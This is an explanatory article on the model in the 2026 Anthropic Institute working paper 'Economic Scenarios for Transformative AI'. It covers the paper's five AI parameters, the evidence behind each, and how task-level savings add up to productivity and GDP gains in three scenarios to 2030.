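# The model behind "Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" (Anthropic Institute, 2026)

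## What the paper is and the economics needed to read it

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* is a working paper that the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic, published in September 2026. Five economists wrote it: Anton Korinek and Charles I. Jones, together with Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. The paper presents a model of the US economy from 2026 to 2030. A user supplies assumptions about AI: how much work it can affect, how widely people use it, how much it saves, and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one. The model converts these into paths for national output, wages, unemployment and the division of income between workers and owners of capital.

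Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia to lead work on transformative AI at Anthropic. Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth and innovation, is also on leave to work at Anthropic. He co-leads a Federal Reserve advisory group on productivity and jobs, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, a notice from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR). McCrory is Anthropic's chief economist. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, heads the Institute.

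### Purpose, publisher and companion tools

Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude. Because the estimates use different frameworks, a reader who compares two forecasts often cannot tell which assumption accounts for the gap. Korinek and colleagues put the competing views into one framework and represent each view as a setting of a few parameters. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios and do not offer them as predictions. Korinek had taken this approach before. *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes his study with Donghyun Suh, which compared a business-as-usual path with two in which transformative AI arrives in 5 or 20 years.

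Clark expects the technology to improve very fast and to spread through the economy more slowly, as he told NPR in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact...* (2026). In the model, this view translates into a high number for the share of work AI can affect and a low one for the share of that work people do with AI. The model multiplies the two shares to get the portion of the economy's labor tasks done with AI. With invented figures, if AI can affect 50 percent of work and people use it for 20 percent of that work, the result is 10 percent. Shares of 25 percent and 40 percent give the same result. Two people who disagree sharply about capability can therefore have similar GDP forecasts.

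The authors hope that data will settle such disagreements, since economists could measure each parameter. That is more plausible for some parameters than for others. Surveys already track how many firms use AI, but the authors concede that nobody can yet estimate precisely how hard it will be for workers displaced by AI to change occupation, because AI has not displaced many. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast capabilities, use and savings are growing, though Axios cautions in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that unrelated economic shocks could blur the early signals.

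Anthropic published the paper and sells the product whose effects it studies. The model's starting estimate of affected work and its range for automation are based partly on records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The authors used Claude as a research and writing assistant, and they state that the views are their own and not necessarily the company's. At a Harvard forum, McCrory said his team is exploring whether Anthropic can steer its technology toward helping workers instead of replacing them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways...* (2026). If that works, the company would have some influence over one of the model's inputs.

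Eighteen outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Emi Nakamura and David Romer, commented on an early draft. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions, so their involvement is not evidence for the results. Several pointed out that AI may raise the return to capital, and several that wages in exposed and unexposed occupations may diverge. The authors added both effects to the model in response. Other objections remain open, including doubts about whether exposed occupations will shrink at all.

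The paper came with an interactive scenario explorer and a survey. The explorer, version 1.0, is on the web page *What will our economic future look like?*. A visitor answers five questions (what AI can do, how much people use it, how much it does by itself, how much more productive it makes people, and how long a displaced worker takes to find a new job) and sees the 2030 economy those answers imply. For the survey, 10,980 US adults answered similar questions in August 2026, and the authors ran these answers through the model.

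Outsiders can reuse the explorer's code. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, extended the scenarios to ten years to study how much redistribution they would require. The original paper stops at 2030, largely because its model leaves out robotics, and that omission matters much more over ten years.

### Output, income and productivity

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and in the United States it is over $30 trillion. The money buyers pay for that output becomes income. Workers earn labor income, and the owners of machines, buildings, software and the computers that run AI earn capital income. The model starts with a labor share of 60%, meaning that 60 cents of each dollar of income goes to labor and the other 40 cents goes to capital. It assumes competitive markets, so labor and capital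 income add up to all of GDP.

Productivity is output relative to the inputs used to make it. The simplest measure is output per worker, which rises if workers become more effective but also if they get more equipment. Total factor productivity, or TFP, removes the second effect. To find its growth, economists take the growth of output and subtract the growth of labor and of capital, each weighted by its share of income. Suppose output and capital both grow 2 percent, labor grows 0.33 percent, and labor receives 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent. TFP growth is 2 − 0.6 × 0.33 − 0.4 × 2, or about 1 percent.

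An elasticity measures how much, in percent, one quantity changes when another changes by 1 percent. Two elasticities are especially important in the model. The elasticity of capital supply is 3, so when the rental rate (the yearly cost of using a unit of capital) rises 1 percent, the capital stock ends up 3 percent larger. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If one kind of task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the rest, buyers want only about 5 percent more of it, so total spending on it falls.

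"Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" reports most changes in natural logarithms. A log change of 0.45 means that the new value is e^0.45, or about 1.57, times the old one, a rise of 57 percent. Small log changes are close to percentage changes, but the gap widens quickly as the changes get larger. The table converts a few values. Its dollar column is not in the paper but follows from simple arithmetic.

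| Log gain in productivity | Rise in output for the same cost | New cost of a task that used to cost $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 percent | $98 |
| 0.30 | 35 percent | $74 |
| 0.45 | 57 percent | $64 |
| 0.80 | 123 percent (2.2 times as much) | $45 |

Logs are convenient because successive changes add up. Two log gains of 0.45 make 0.90, which is equivalent to two rises of 57 percent compounding to 146 percent. Logs also turn products into sums. The average wage equals output per worker times the labor share, so the log change in the wage is the sum of the log changes in those two. Many of the paper's formulas are additive first-order approximations, which are accurate when AI's effects are small. The simulations solve the exact equations, and their results can differ noticeably from the approximations when the effects are large.

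### The economy without AI

GDP would grow between now and 2030 even without AI, so Korinek and colleagues isolate AI's contribution by constructing a no-AI path and stating most results as gaps from it. On this path, the ideas stock, which is the accumulated knowledge that makes workers more productive on every task, grows 1.67 percent a year, and the labor force grows 0.33 percent. Together they give GDP growth of 2 percent a year, which takes an index of 100 in 2024 to 112.7 at the start of 2030. The wage grows at the same rate as the ideas stock, while the labor share, the return to capital and the unemployment rate stay constant.

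A wage can be below its no-AI path and still be higher than it was in mid-2026. For example, a wage 5 percent below the path at the start of 2030 would still be slightly above its mid-2026 level, because three and a half years of growth at 1.67 percent a year would have raised it by 6 percent without AI. The paper gives unemployment as a plain rate and employment in the occupations AI affects as a change since mid-2026, rather than as gaps from the no-AI path.

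The constant labor share is a simplification, since the US labor share was falling long before AI. Axios put the share at a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, though the level depends on whose pay statisticians count, and 60 percent is a conventional figure. The trend matters more than the level here because the model attributes any fall after 2024 to AI. According to the paper, the share fell by a little over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980, or roughly a tenth of a point a year. At that rate it would fall by well under one point in six years, which matters only where AI's own effect is about as small.

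### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The model breaks jobs into tasks instead of treating a job as something AI either can or cannot do. Anthropic uses a nurse's job as an example. AI cannot bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions. This is augmentation, in which a worker still does the task with AI's help. AI may also record a patient's vital signs without the nurse, which is automation, and in the model that task then passes from labor to capital. The nurse's job continues with a different set of tasks, which can include new ones such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency.

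"Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" also distinguishes a task from an instance of it. Reviewing contracts is a task, and each review of a contract is an instance. AI spreads instance by instance, so at any given time law firms review some contracts with AI and others without it. This distinction lets the model represent what AI can do separately from what people use it for.

Economists have developed this view of work over several decades. In 1998 Joseph Zeira modeled production as a set of tasks that firms automate once machines cost less than workers. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane described occupations by the tasks they involve, which helped explain why computers took over routine work while making analysts and managers more productive. In 2018 Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added a race between automation, which takes tasks from workers, and the creation of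 new tasks for them. In the simplest task models, workers who lose their tasks move straight to other ones, so nobody is unemployed. To model unemployment, Korinek and colleagues use the search theory of Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides, in which job seekers and employers need time to find each other, so people can be out of work while jobs are vacant.

### Two groups of occupations

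The model sorts all workers into two groups. The first works in cognitive occupations, which employed 62.4 percent of workers in 2025. These are management, professional, sales and office jobs, from software development, law and teaching to retail sales and clerical work. The explorer labels these workers "knowledge workers". The remaining 37.6 percent work in all other occupations, including construction, repair, factory production, transportation, food service, cleaning, protective services and personal care. Everyone in the model starts on the same wage, so these percentages are also the groups' starting shares of total pay.

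In the model, AI affects only tasks in the cognitive group. An electrician's tasks don't change, though the electrician's wage can change a great deal as the rest of the economy changes. Any division into two groups is crude, and this one fits nurses oddly. Official statistics place registered nurses among healthcare practitioners, which the paper counts as cognitive, yet the explorer names nursing as a job that displaced coders might move into.

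### From AI to unemployment

The model links AI to unemployment through a chain of effects:

1. Five numbers describe AI in production. The affected mass is the share of the economy's labor tasks, weighted by pay, that AI affects. The diffusion share is the fraction of affected instances that people actually perform with AI, and the gain per instance is the saving on each. The automation share is the fraction of AI-performed instances that AI does outright. The reinstatement ratio is the number of new human tasks for each task automated.
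2. Every instance performed with AI costs less than before. Added up across the economy, the savings raise productivity and GDP.
3. Automated work runs on capital, so firms want more of it. Capital takes time to build, its rental rate rises, and part of the savings goes to its owners.
4. The average wage receives the rest. If firms could get any amount of capital at an unchanged price, workers would receive the entire gain. If capital is scarce enough, the average wage can fall below its no-AI path.
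5. Cognitive occupations need fewer workers for a given output, while a richer economy wants more of the work that AI does not touch. This fixes target employment, the number of workers each group would have if people could change groups freely and at once.
6. People cannot do that. The cognitive wage falls only gradually toward the level at which firms would keep everyone, and until it gets there firms lay workers off. Many of these workers must look for jobs in unfamiliar occupations, where employers take time to hire. Unemployment rises by the number of workers the cognitive occupations have released and the others have not yet absorbed.
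7. A larger GDP also pays for more research, which adds to the ideas stock and raises output again. The authors find this effect small before 2030.

Korinek and colleagues run the chain for three scenarios, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change. All three start from the same mid-2026 estimates of how much work AI affects and how much of that work people do with AI. They differ in how far AI advances by the start of 2030 and in how disruptive a given amount of AI is for workers. These two differences mostly go together. The extreme scenario has the most capable AI, the most automation, no new human tasks and the hardest search for a job in another occupation, although growing occupations also advertise jobs fastest in it. A reader who compares the extreme and modest scenarios therefore cannot tell which assumption produced the difference in results. To find out, the reader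 has to change one input at a time, which the explorer allows.

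## The five numbers that describe AI in the model

Everything the model produces starts from five numbers about AI, which Korinek and colleagues choose for each scenario. The model does not revise them as its economy changes. If pay for legal work fell by a tenth, for instance, law firms in the model would keep adopting AI at the same pace, even though lower pay would give them less reason to replace lawyers.

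### Contract review as an example

Suppose contract review accounts for 0.1% of all US pay, and consider 1,000 typical reviews that cost $100 each before AI. These figures are invented, but the AI values below come from the substantial scenario at the start of 2030.

The affected mass (m) is the share of total pay before AI that goes to tasks AI can help with or take over. Even if AI can only help with contract review, the whole task counts and adds 0.001 to m. All affected tasks together bring m to 0.30.

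At a diffusion share (d) of 0.40, firms use AI for 400 of the 1,000 reviews and do the other 600 as before, even though AI could help with those too. A new AI system that can review contracts raises m at once, but the number of reviews done with AI grows only as firms adopt it.

A gain per instance (a) of 0.45 in logs cuts the cost of a review from $100 to about $64. The gain applies only to the 400 reviews, so the average cost of all 1,000 falls only to about $85.50. The gain is net of the cost of any time a lawyer spends checking and correcting the AI's work.

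Among reviews that use AI, the automation share (ψ) is the fraction that AI does by itself. At a ψ of 0.75, AI does 300 of the 400 reviews by itself and lawyers do the other 100 with its help. Those 300 are 30 percent of all reviews. An assisted lawyer finishes in 38 minutes what used to take an hour. For an automated review, the $64 pays for software and computing instead of a lawyer's time. In the model, the firm saves the same amount on either kind of review, at the prices of the no-AI path. Automation and augmentation differ in who receives the money.

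At a reinstatement ratio (ρ) of 0.25, the 300 automated reviews lead to new tasks that carry as much weight as 75 reviews, so people lose a net 225 reviews' worth of work. One new task might be auditing the AI's judgments across a company's whole stock of contracts. New tasks differ from augmentation, although people work alongside AI in both cases. A lawyer who reviews a contract with AI is doing an old task, whereas the audit did not exist before. In the model, new tasks belong to cognitive occupations, and workers there can take them up immediately. New tasks add nothing to output by themselves and only shift the division of work back toward people.

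### Values in the three scenarios

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected mass (m) | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion share (d) | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per instance (a), in logs | 0.30, 0.35 or 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share (ψ) | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Reinstatement ratio (ρ) | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
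| Labor task instances done with AI (m × d) | 1.4 percent | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |

The 0.14 is the only measurement in the table, and it is an average over data on how people use Claude. The diffusion share of 0.10 is a judgment informed by survey data. The starting gains, the automation shares of 0.50 and 0.75, and the reinstatement ratio of 0.50 are assumptions, each close to a published estimate. Every value for 2030 is an assumption.

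The affected mass and the diffusion share enter the model's equations only as a product, shown in the last row of the table. Compared with mid-2026, this product roughly triples in the modest scenario, and grows almost ninefold in the substantial one and 21-fold in the extreme one. In 2030, the share of cognitive work done with AI is higher than the product, at about 6, 19 and 48 percent in the three scenarios, because all of the AI use is in cognitive work.

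The automation share and the reinstatement ratio widen these differences. The net share of labor tasks that people lose is m × d × ψ × (1 − ρ), which is 1 percent, 6.75 percent and 27 percent, going from the modest scenario to the extreme one. The extreme scenario therefore has 7.5 times the AI use of the modest one but 27 times the net loss of human tasks.

### The paths from mid-2026 to 2030

The affected mass and the diffusion share follow logistic curves. These are S-shaped paths that rise slowly, then faster, and then level off toward a ceiling. For the affected mass the formula is

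m(t) = M / (1 + e^(−κ(t − T)))

where M is the ceiling, T is the date at which m reaches half the ceiling, and κ is the slope. The ceiling is 0.624 for the affected mass, since that is all cognitive work, and 1 for the diffusion share. Korinek and colleagues fix the values in mid-2026 and at the start of 2030, three and a half years later, and the slope follows from them. In the substantial scenario, where m goes from 0.14 to 0.30,

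κ = (1/3.5) × ln[(0.624 − 0.14)/0.14 × 0.30/(0.624 − 0.30)] = (1/3.5) × ln(3.20) = 0.33.

A slope of 0.33 means that the ratio of affected to unaffected cognitive work grows by 39 percent a year. The ratio is 0.29 (0.14 / 0.484) in mid-2026 and reaches 0.93 by 2030. The same calculation gives slopes of 0.14 in the modest scenario and 0.75 in the extreme one. The slopes for the diffusion share are 0.23, 0.51 and 0.74, from the modest scenario to the extreme one.

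The scenarios are close together at first. With these slopes, the formula gives 2.2 percent of labor task instances done with AI at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 3.9 percent in the substantial one and 7.5 percent in the extreme one. Two years later the shares are 4, 12 and 30 percent.

The gain per instance follows a straight line instead. It stays at 0.30 in the modest scenario, starts at 0.35 and rises by 0.028 a year in the substantial one, and starts at 0.45 and rises by 0.10 a year in the extreme one. The three scenarios therefore differ in how much AI saves today, even though they have the same values for how much work it affects and how widely people use it.

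### Evidence for the affected mass

The 0.14 comes from a measure called observed exposure, which Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published for Anthropic in March 2026. They began with O*NET, a database that lists the tasks of about 800 US occupations. A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and if people use Claude for it often enough at work. Fully automated use gets full weight and assistive use gets half. Each occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on them. Computer programmers score 0.75 and data entry keyers 0.67, while 30 percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, such as cooks and bartenders. The average is 0.22 in cognitive occupations, 0.01 in the others and 0.14 overall.

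Korinek and colleagues call the figure conservative, with good reason. The data are from late 2025 and cover only one of several AI assistants. Counting assistive use at half weight also seems inconsistent with the model, which treats a task that AI only assists as fully affected. If all recorded use were assistive, removing the half weight would double the figure to 0.28. The averages also match those obtained by weighting jobs by employment, whereas the model's definition weights them by pay. Workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs earn 47 percent more than those with no exposure, so weighting by pay would raise the figure further.

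Claude users surveyed about their work also said AI could do a larger share of it than observed exposure implies for their occupations, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic began the survey in April 2026, and its June Economic Index report linked about 9,700 responses to usage records. The respondents use Claude frequently and are probably not representative of their occupations as a whole.

A more basic problem is that observed exposure partly measures use. By one set of ratings, language models could speed up 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33 percent. The 0.14 therefore already reflects much of the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. The model then multiplies the 0.14 by a diffusion share of 0.10, which adjusts for limited use again. The two steps differ because observed exposure reflects whether people use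 AI for a type of task at all, while the diffusion share measures how often they do. But m leaves out tasks that AI could do and nobody yet uses it for. By the model's definition, m should include these tasks, with a diffusion share of zero.

The 2030 values use a different measure. They span the range of ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues in *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), which also produce the 94 percent. A task counts fully if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, and counts half if that would take additional software. Korinek and colleagues take 0.2 as the low end of these ratings, 0.3 as the middle and 0.5 as near the high end. Using the ratings this way creates two problems. First, they reflect the language models of early 2023, so even the extreme scenario's affected mass for 2030 is within the range that raters considered feasible seven years earlier. Yet Anthropic's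 scenario explorer describes that scenario as one in which AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge work, a much stronger condition than speeding the work up. Second, the ratings require a doubling of speed, a log gain of 0.69, while the modest and substantial scenarios assume average gains of 0.30 and 0.45, and more tasks would qualify at a lower threshold.

An error in the starting value has a limited effect. "Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" sets the 2030 values separately, so a higher start would mean that more of the change has already happened. The 2030 values matter far more, and no measurement supports them.

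### Evidence for the diffusion share

No survey measures the diffusion share. Surveys ask whether a firm uses AI, and few firms could say what fraction of their contract reviews or sales emails involve it. Korinek and colleagues start from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Using that survey, Kathryn Bonney and colleagues found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that 18 percent of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. Workers used AI in their own tasks at 23 percent of firms, or 41 percent when weighted by employment. Among firms that had adopted AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions.

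"Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" sets the diffusion share, d, at 0.10, well below all of these figures, because firms that use AI still do most things without it. The paper gives no formula for deriving d from those figures. If 32 to 41 percent of employees work where someone uses AI, a d of 0.10 implies that those workplaces use it for roughly a quarter to a third of the instances it could affect. That is possible, but it seems high for firms that use AI in only a few functions.

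Other surveys give very different adoption rates, depending on whom they ask. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), about 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, just under 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

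That figure allows a rough check on the model. In mid-2026, the model has AI involved in 1.4 percent of all labor task instances (0.14 times 0.10), or about 2.2 percent of cognitive work. Executives are not typical cognitive workers, and time spent with AI is not the same as the share of work done with it. Still, the two numbers are similar, and if anything the model starts a little low. This is more reassuring than the separate evidence for 0.14 or 0.10, because only their product affects the results.

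Adoption has risen in newer Census readings. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a rate between 17 and 20 percent from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. The rate for the whole second quarter was just over 21 percent, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper covered by TechInformed. It reached 24.6 percent in the survey covering September 21 to October 4, up from 17.3 percent in early November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the rate averaged 40.7 percent over the six surveys up to late October, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

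Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the Census Bureau asked about AI used in producing goods or services until November 2025, and has since asked about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Payment records show an even higher rate, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

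The rise from 17.3 to 24.6 percent amounts to growth of nearly 50 percent a year. In the year after mid-2026, the diffusion share grows by 23 percent in the modest scenario, 56 percent in the substantial one and 89 percent in the extreme one. Recent adoption is closest to the substantial path, but the comparison is crude because the Census counts the firms that use AI, not how much they use it. The diffusion share can grow faster than the number of adopters if existing users extend AI to more of their work, or more slowly if new adopters use it lightly.

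The 2030 values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are a compromise between two precedents. Generative AI has spread faster than most earlier technologies, but electric motors and hybrid corn took decades to reach most of the factories and farms that eventually used them. The data don't yet strongly favor any one of the three values.

### Evidence for the gain per instance

The starting gains of 0.30 to 0.45 correspond to cost savings of 26 to 36 percent on each instance. Korinek and colleagues draw on field trials and on evidence from the firms that are most advanced in using AI. In the best known trial, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents who received suggested replies from an AI assistant. The agents resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour, a log gain of 0.14. That is less than half the model's lowest starting value,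 but it is an average over all chats, including those in which the agent ignored the suggestions. The gain would be larger on chats where the agent used them, and the technology was several years older than today's.

Alex Tamkin and McCrory obtained a much higher estimate in November 2025. They had Claude estimate from its conversations how long tasks would take with and without AI. The average log gain was 1.6, which means that AI makes people about five times as fast. The estimate leaves out time people spend on the task after the conversation, such as checking the answer. The model's starting gains are about a quarter of this log gain.

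Checking AI's work becomes more important as people delegate more to it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that employees there produced more code, made more sales and processed more contracts per person as they adopted AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). But the agents produced more than people could read. Even non-technical employees would have needed half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote. A firm must either give up part of the saving to read it all or accept more errors.

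The gain is hard to estimate from whole-firm results. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. When AI is used for about 2 percent of cognitive work, even a large saving on each instance would be hard to notice across a whole firm. Data on individual tasks would be better, and the Census Bureau has started to collect them. In August 2026 it released figures on how much faster workers finish tasks with AI, which CBS News covered in *How much time does AI save at work?*

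People tend to use AI first where it saves the most, so the average gain should fall as use spreads to less suitable work, unless the technology improves. The modest scenario assumes some improvement, because AI use nearly triples while the average gain stays the same. The extreme scenario assumes much more, because use grows 21-fold and the gain, measured in logs, almost doubles.

### Evidence for the automation share

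The Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on Claude use, sorts conversations into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task with little further input. Examples include plain instructions, such as a request to translate a document, and short exchanges in which the user asks for adjustments. In augmentation, the user learns something, develops work with Claude or asks for feedback. In the September 2025 report, Ruth Appel and colleagues at Anthropic found automation in about half of use on Claude.ai, the chat product, and in 77 percent of business use through the API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software. These shares are close to the automation shares in the modest and substantial scenarios. The extreme scenario's share of 0.90 represents a world where AI agents do most of the work people give them, and it has no direct counterpart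 in the data.

The Index defines automation more loosely than the model does. When an employee asks Claude to translate a document, reads the result and sends it to a client, the Index counts that as automation. In the model, an automated instance involves no worker, so the Index shares are probably too high for ψ. Among firms that use AI, 66 percent told the Census Bureau that they use it only to augment tasks, and only 2 percent of firms reported AI-related cuts in employment. These figures count firms, not task instances, so a few firms that automate heavily could still account for much of the work. Still, given these figures, 0.50 looks less like a cautious lower bound than the paper's label for the scenario suggests.

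Holding the automation share constant until 2030 fits chat use so far, where the split between automation and augmentation has changed little. By November 2025, augmentation had edged back above half of Claude.ai conversations, to 52 percent, with automation at 45 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Anthropic reported that API use remained mostly automated.

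Anthropic's June 2026 report describes a move from chat toward long sessions in which Claude works as an agent, especially in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Writing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds with Claude in chat, but only one human request in a typical Claude Code session. In mid-November the dashboard of Anthropic's Economic Index still listed June 26 as its last update, so that series has no newer reading. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. The overall automation share is therefore probably rising, even though it is stable within each product.

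Holding the automation share constant has a limited effect on the model's 2030 results, which depend mainly on the share in 2030. Suppose that in the extreme scenario the share rose in a straight line from 0.50 in mid-2026 to 0.90 in 2030, instead of being 0.90 throughout. AI would then automate about 8 percent more work between the start of 2028 and the start of 2030, because it would have automated less before 2028. This figure comes from a simple calculation that is not in the paper. Job losses would also be slightly more concentrated in time. The paper's equations allow for a rising share, so it would be easy to include one.

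Treating the automation share, ψ, as a property of the technology is harder to defend. In the model, firms don't choose whether AI takes over an instance or assists a worker with it. But according to Anthropic's June report, about two thirds of the difference in autonomy between Claude Code and chat arises because people delegate more of the work to Claude Code on the same kind of task. If the same request can be augmentation in one product and automation in another, ψ depends partly on what AI companies build and what employers choose, and both can respond to wages, regulation and the cost of mistakes.

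### Evidence for the reinstatement ratio

The modest scenario's 0.50 comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 study of the US economy, *Automation and New Tasks*. They estimated that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but amounted to about half of them from 1987 to 2017. They inferred both flows from changes in industries' labor shares rather than counting tasks. The substantial scenario's 0.25 and the extreme scenario's 0 have no historical basis. These values represent the possibility that AI will also be able to do much of the new work it creates.

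Using the estimate for 2030 means extrapolating in two ways. The estimate covers thirty years, in which new kinds of work had time to develop, while the model covers less than four. It also covers the whole economy, including new work unrelated to the machines that replaced old work, whereas the model ties new tasks to AI and places all of them in cognitive occupations. If new work takes years to appear, 0.50 is too high for the period up to 2030, even if the historical pattern eventually repeats.

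Evidence from companies that already make heavy use of AI suggests that zero is too low. Anthropic employees now spend time building tools to track their agents and monitoring the agents' work, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles around AI. They also described few layoffs but reduced hiring. None of this gives a ratio, because nobody has compared the amount of new work with the amount that AI has taken over. The 58 companies are also customers of Anthropic, which studied them.

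A constant ratio is also less plausible than a constant automation share. The historical estimate fell by half from one period to the next. Within a single wave of technology, the ratio would probably start low, because automation comes first and employers then discover what new work they need. It could fall again later if AI learns to do that work too. With the model's fixed ratio, new tasks appear in step with automation from the beginning. This reduces the early losses in the modest and substantial scenarios, but new tasks don't reduce losses at any point in the extreme scenario.

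## How savings on single tasks add up to GDP

In the substantial scenario, AI lowers the cost of a contract review from $100 to $64. The effect of such savings on GDP depends on how tasks combine to produce output. For example, a law firm that reviews contracts faster still has to meet clients and appear in court. The model represents this with a production function, a formula that gives total output for any combination of tasks.

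### Tasks as weak links

Korinek and colleagues use the formula

Y = [Σ ω_i^(1/σ) × y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is GDP, y_i is the amount of task instance i, ω_i is that instance's share of total spending before AI, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At the paper's value of σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to

Y = 1 / Σ (ω_i / q_i)

where Y and q_i are now GDP and the amount of instance i relative to their levels before AI.

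A car's average speed over a trip follows the same formula. Doubling the speed on half of the route raises the average by a third. Even if the speed on that half were unlimited, the average would only double, because the other half would take as long as before. Tasks that limit each other in this way are complements, and economists call the slow ones weak links. If σ were one or higher, an unlimited amount of a single task would make output unlimited.

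Unlike the car, an economy can move resources to the slow part. If AI did half of all tasks at no cost and everyone who used to do them switched to the other half, output would quadruple instead of doubling. GDP, like unemployment, therefore depends on how easily workers can move.

A second formula describes who performs an instance:

y_i = A × α_L × ℓ_i + α_K × k_i

Here ℓ_i and k_i are the labor and capital used, α_L and α_K are their productivities on that instance, and A is the ideas stock. Either labor or capital can do the whole job, so the firm uses whichever is cheaper. AI can raise α_L (augmentation) or raise α_K until capital is cheaper (automation). A firm would return an automated review to a lawyer only if the rental rate rose, relative to the wage, by more than the gain per instance. Even in the extreme scenario, the rental rate rises by about 0.27 in logs relative to the cognitive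 wage, which is less than the gain of 0.80, so the review stays automated.

The model applies σ = 0.5 within a task too, which is harder to accept. It treats contract reviews by AI and by lawyers as complements, although a client would probably see them as substitutes. Cheap AI reviews would draw business away from lawyers, but in the model this happens only as the diffusion share follows its preset path.

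### The productivity formula

Charles Hulten's 1978 theorem gives a simple way to calculate how savings on tasks affect total factor productivity (TFP). In an efficient economy, a small fall in the cost of one activity raises TFP by the size of the fall times the activity's share of spending. The value of σ does not affect this result because firms have already put workers and machines where they are worth most, so moving a few of them brings almost no further gain.

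In the substantial scenario, people use AI for 12 percent of labor task instances. Labor tasks account for 60 percent of spending, so AI makes 7.2 percent of spending cheaper, by 0.45 in logs. With s_L for the labor share, the gain is

Δ ln TFP ≈ s_L × m × d × a = 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent.

Neither the automation share nor the reinstatement ratio appears in this formula, because the model assumes that automation and augmentation save the same amount and that new tasks save nothing. In practice, savings from automation and augmentation could differ. If automating a review saved 10 percent and assisting a lawyer with it saved 36 percent, a higher automation share would lower the average gain and therefore TFP.

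The theorem is only approximate for a saving as large as 36 percent. On $100 of reviews, AI saves $36 if the number of reviews stays the same. Buyers also benefit from ordering more reviews at the lower price, which brings the gain to about $40. The formula gives $45 because it holds the spending share of AI-performed work constant. With σ below one, that share shrinks as the work gets cheaper, so later parts of the saving add less to the gain. The exact TFP gain is 0.029, compared with 0.032 from the formula. In the extreme scenario, the exact gain is 0.122, compared with 0.144.

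### Why GDP rises more than productivity

In the substantial scenario, TFP ends up 3.1 percent above its no-AI path, including a small contribution from new ideas. GDP ends up 8.3 percent above its path. Most of the difference between the two gains comes from additional capital.

When a lawyer uses AI to review a contract, the only resource freed is the time the lawyer saves. If software and computers do the whole review instead, the lawyer can spend all the time it would have taken on other work. The economy then has more machines and the same number of potential workers. Higher productivity also makes investment in general more attractive, which adds further capital.

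Growth accounting weights the additional capital by capital's share of income. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent above the no-AI path, or 0.129 in logs. Capital's share of income rises from 40 to 43.9 percent, so its average weight is about 0.42, and the additional capital adds 0.42 × 0.129 = 0.054 to log GDP. Unemployment rises from 3.8 to 4.6 percent, which subtracts about 0.005. With the 0.031 from TFP, the total is 0.080, which puts GDP 8.3 percent above the no-AI path. The table gives the same calculation for all three scenarios, using the paper's 2030 results.

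| Contribution to the GDP gap in 2030 (log change × 100) | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.7 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| Additional capital | 0.9 | 5.4 | 21.2 |
| Lower employment | −0.1 | −0.5 | −4.6 |
| GDP gap the paper reports | 1.6 | 8.0 | 28.1 |

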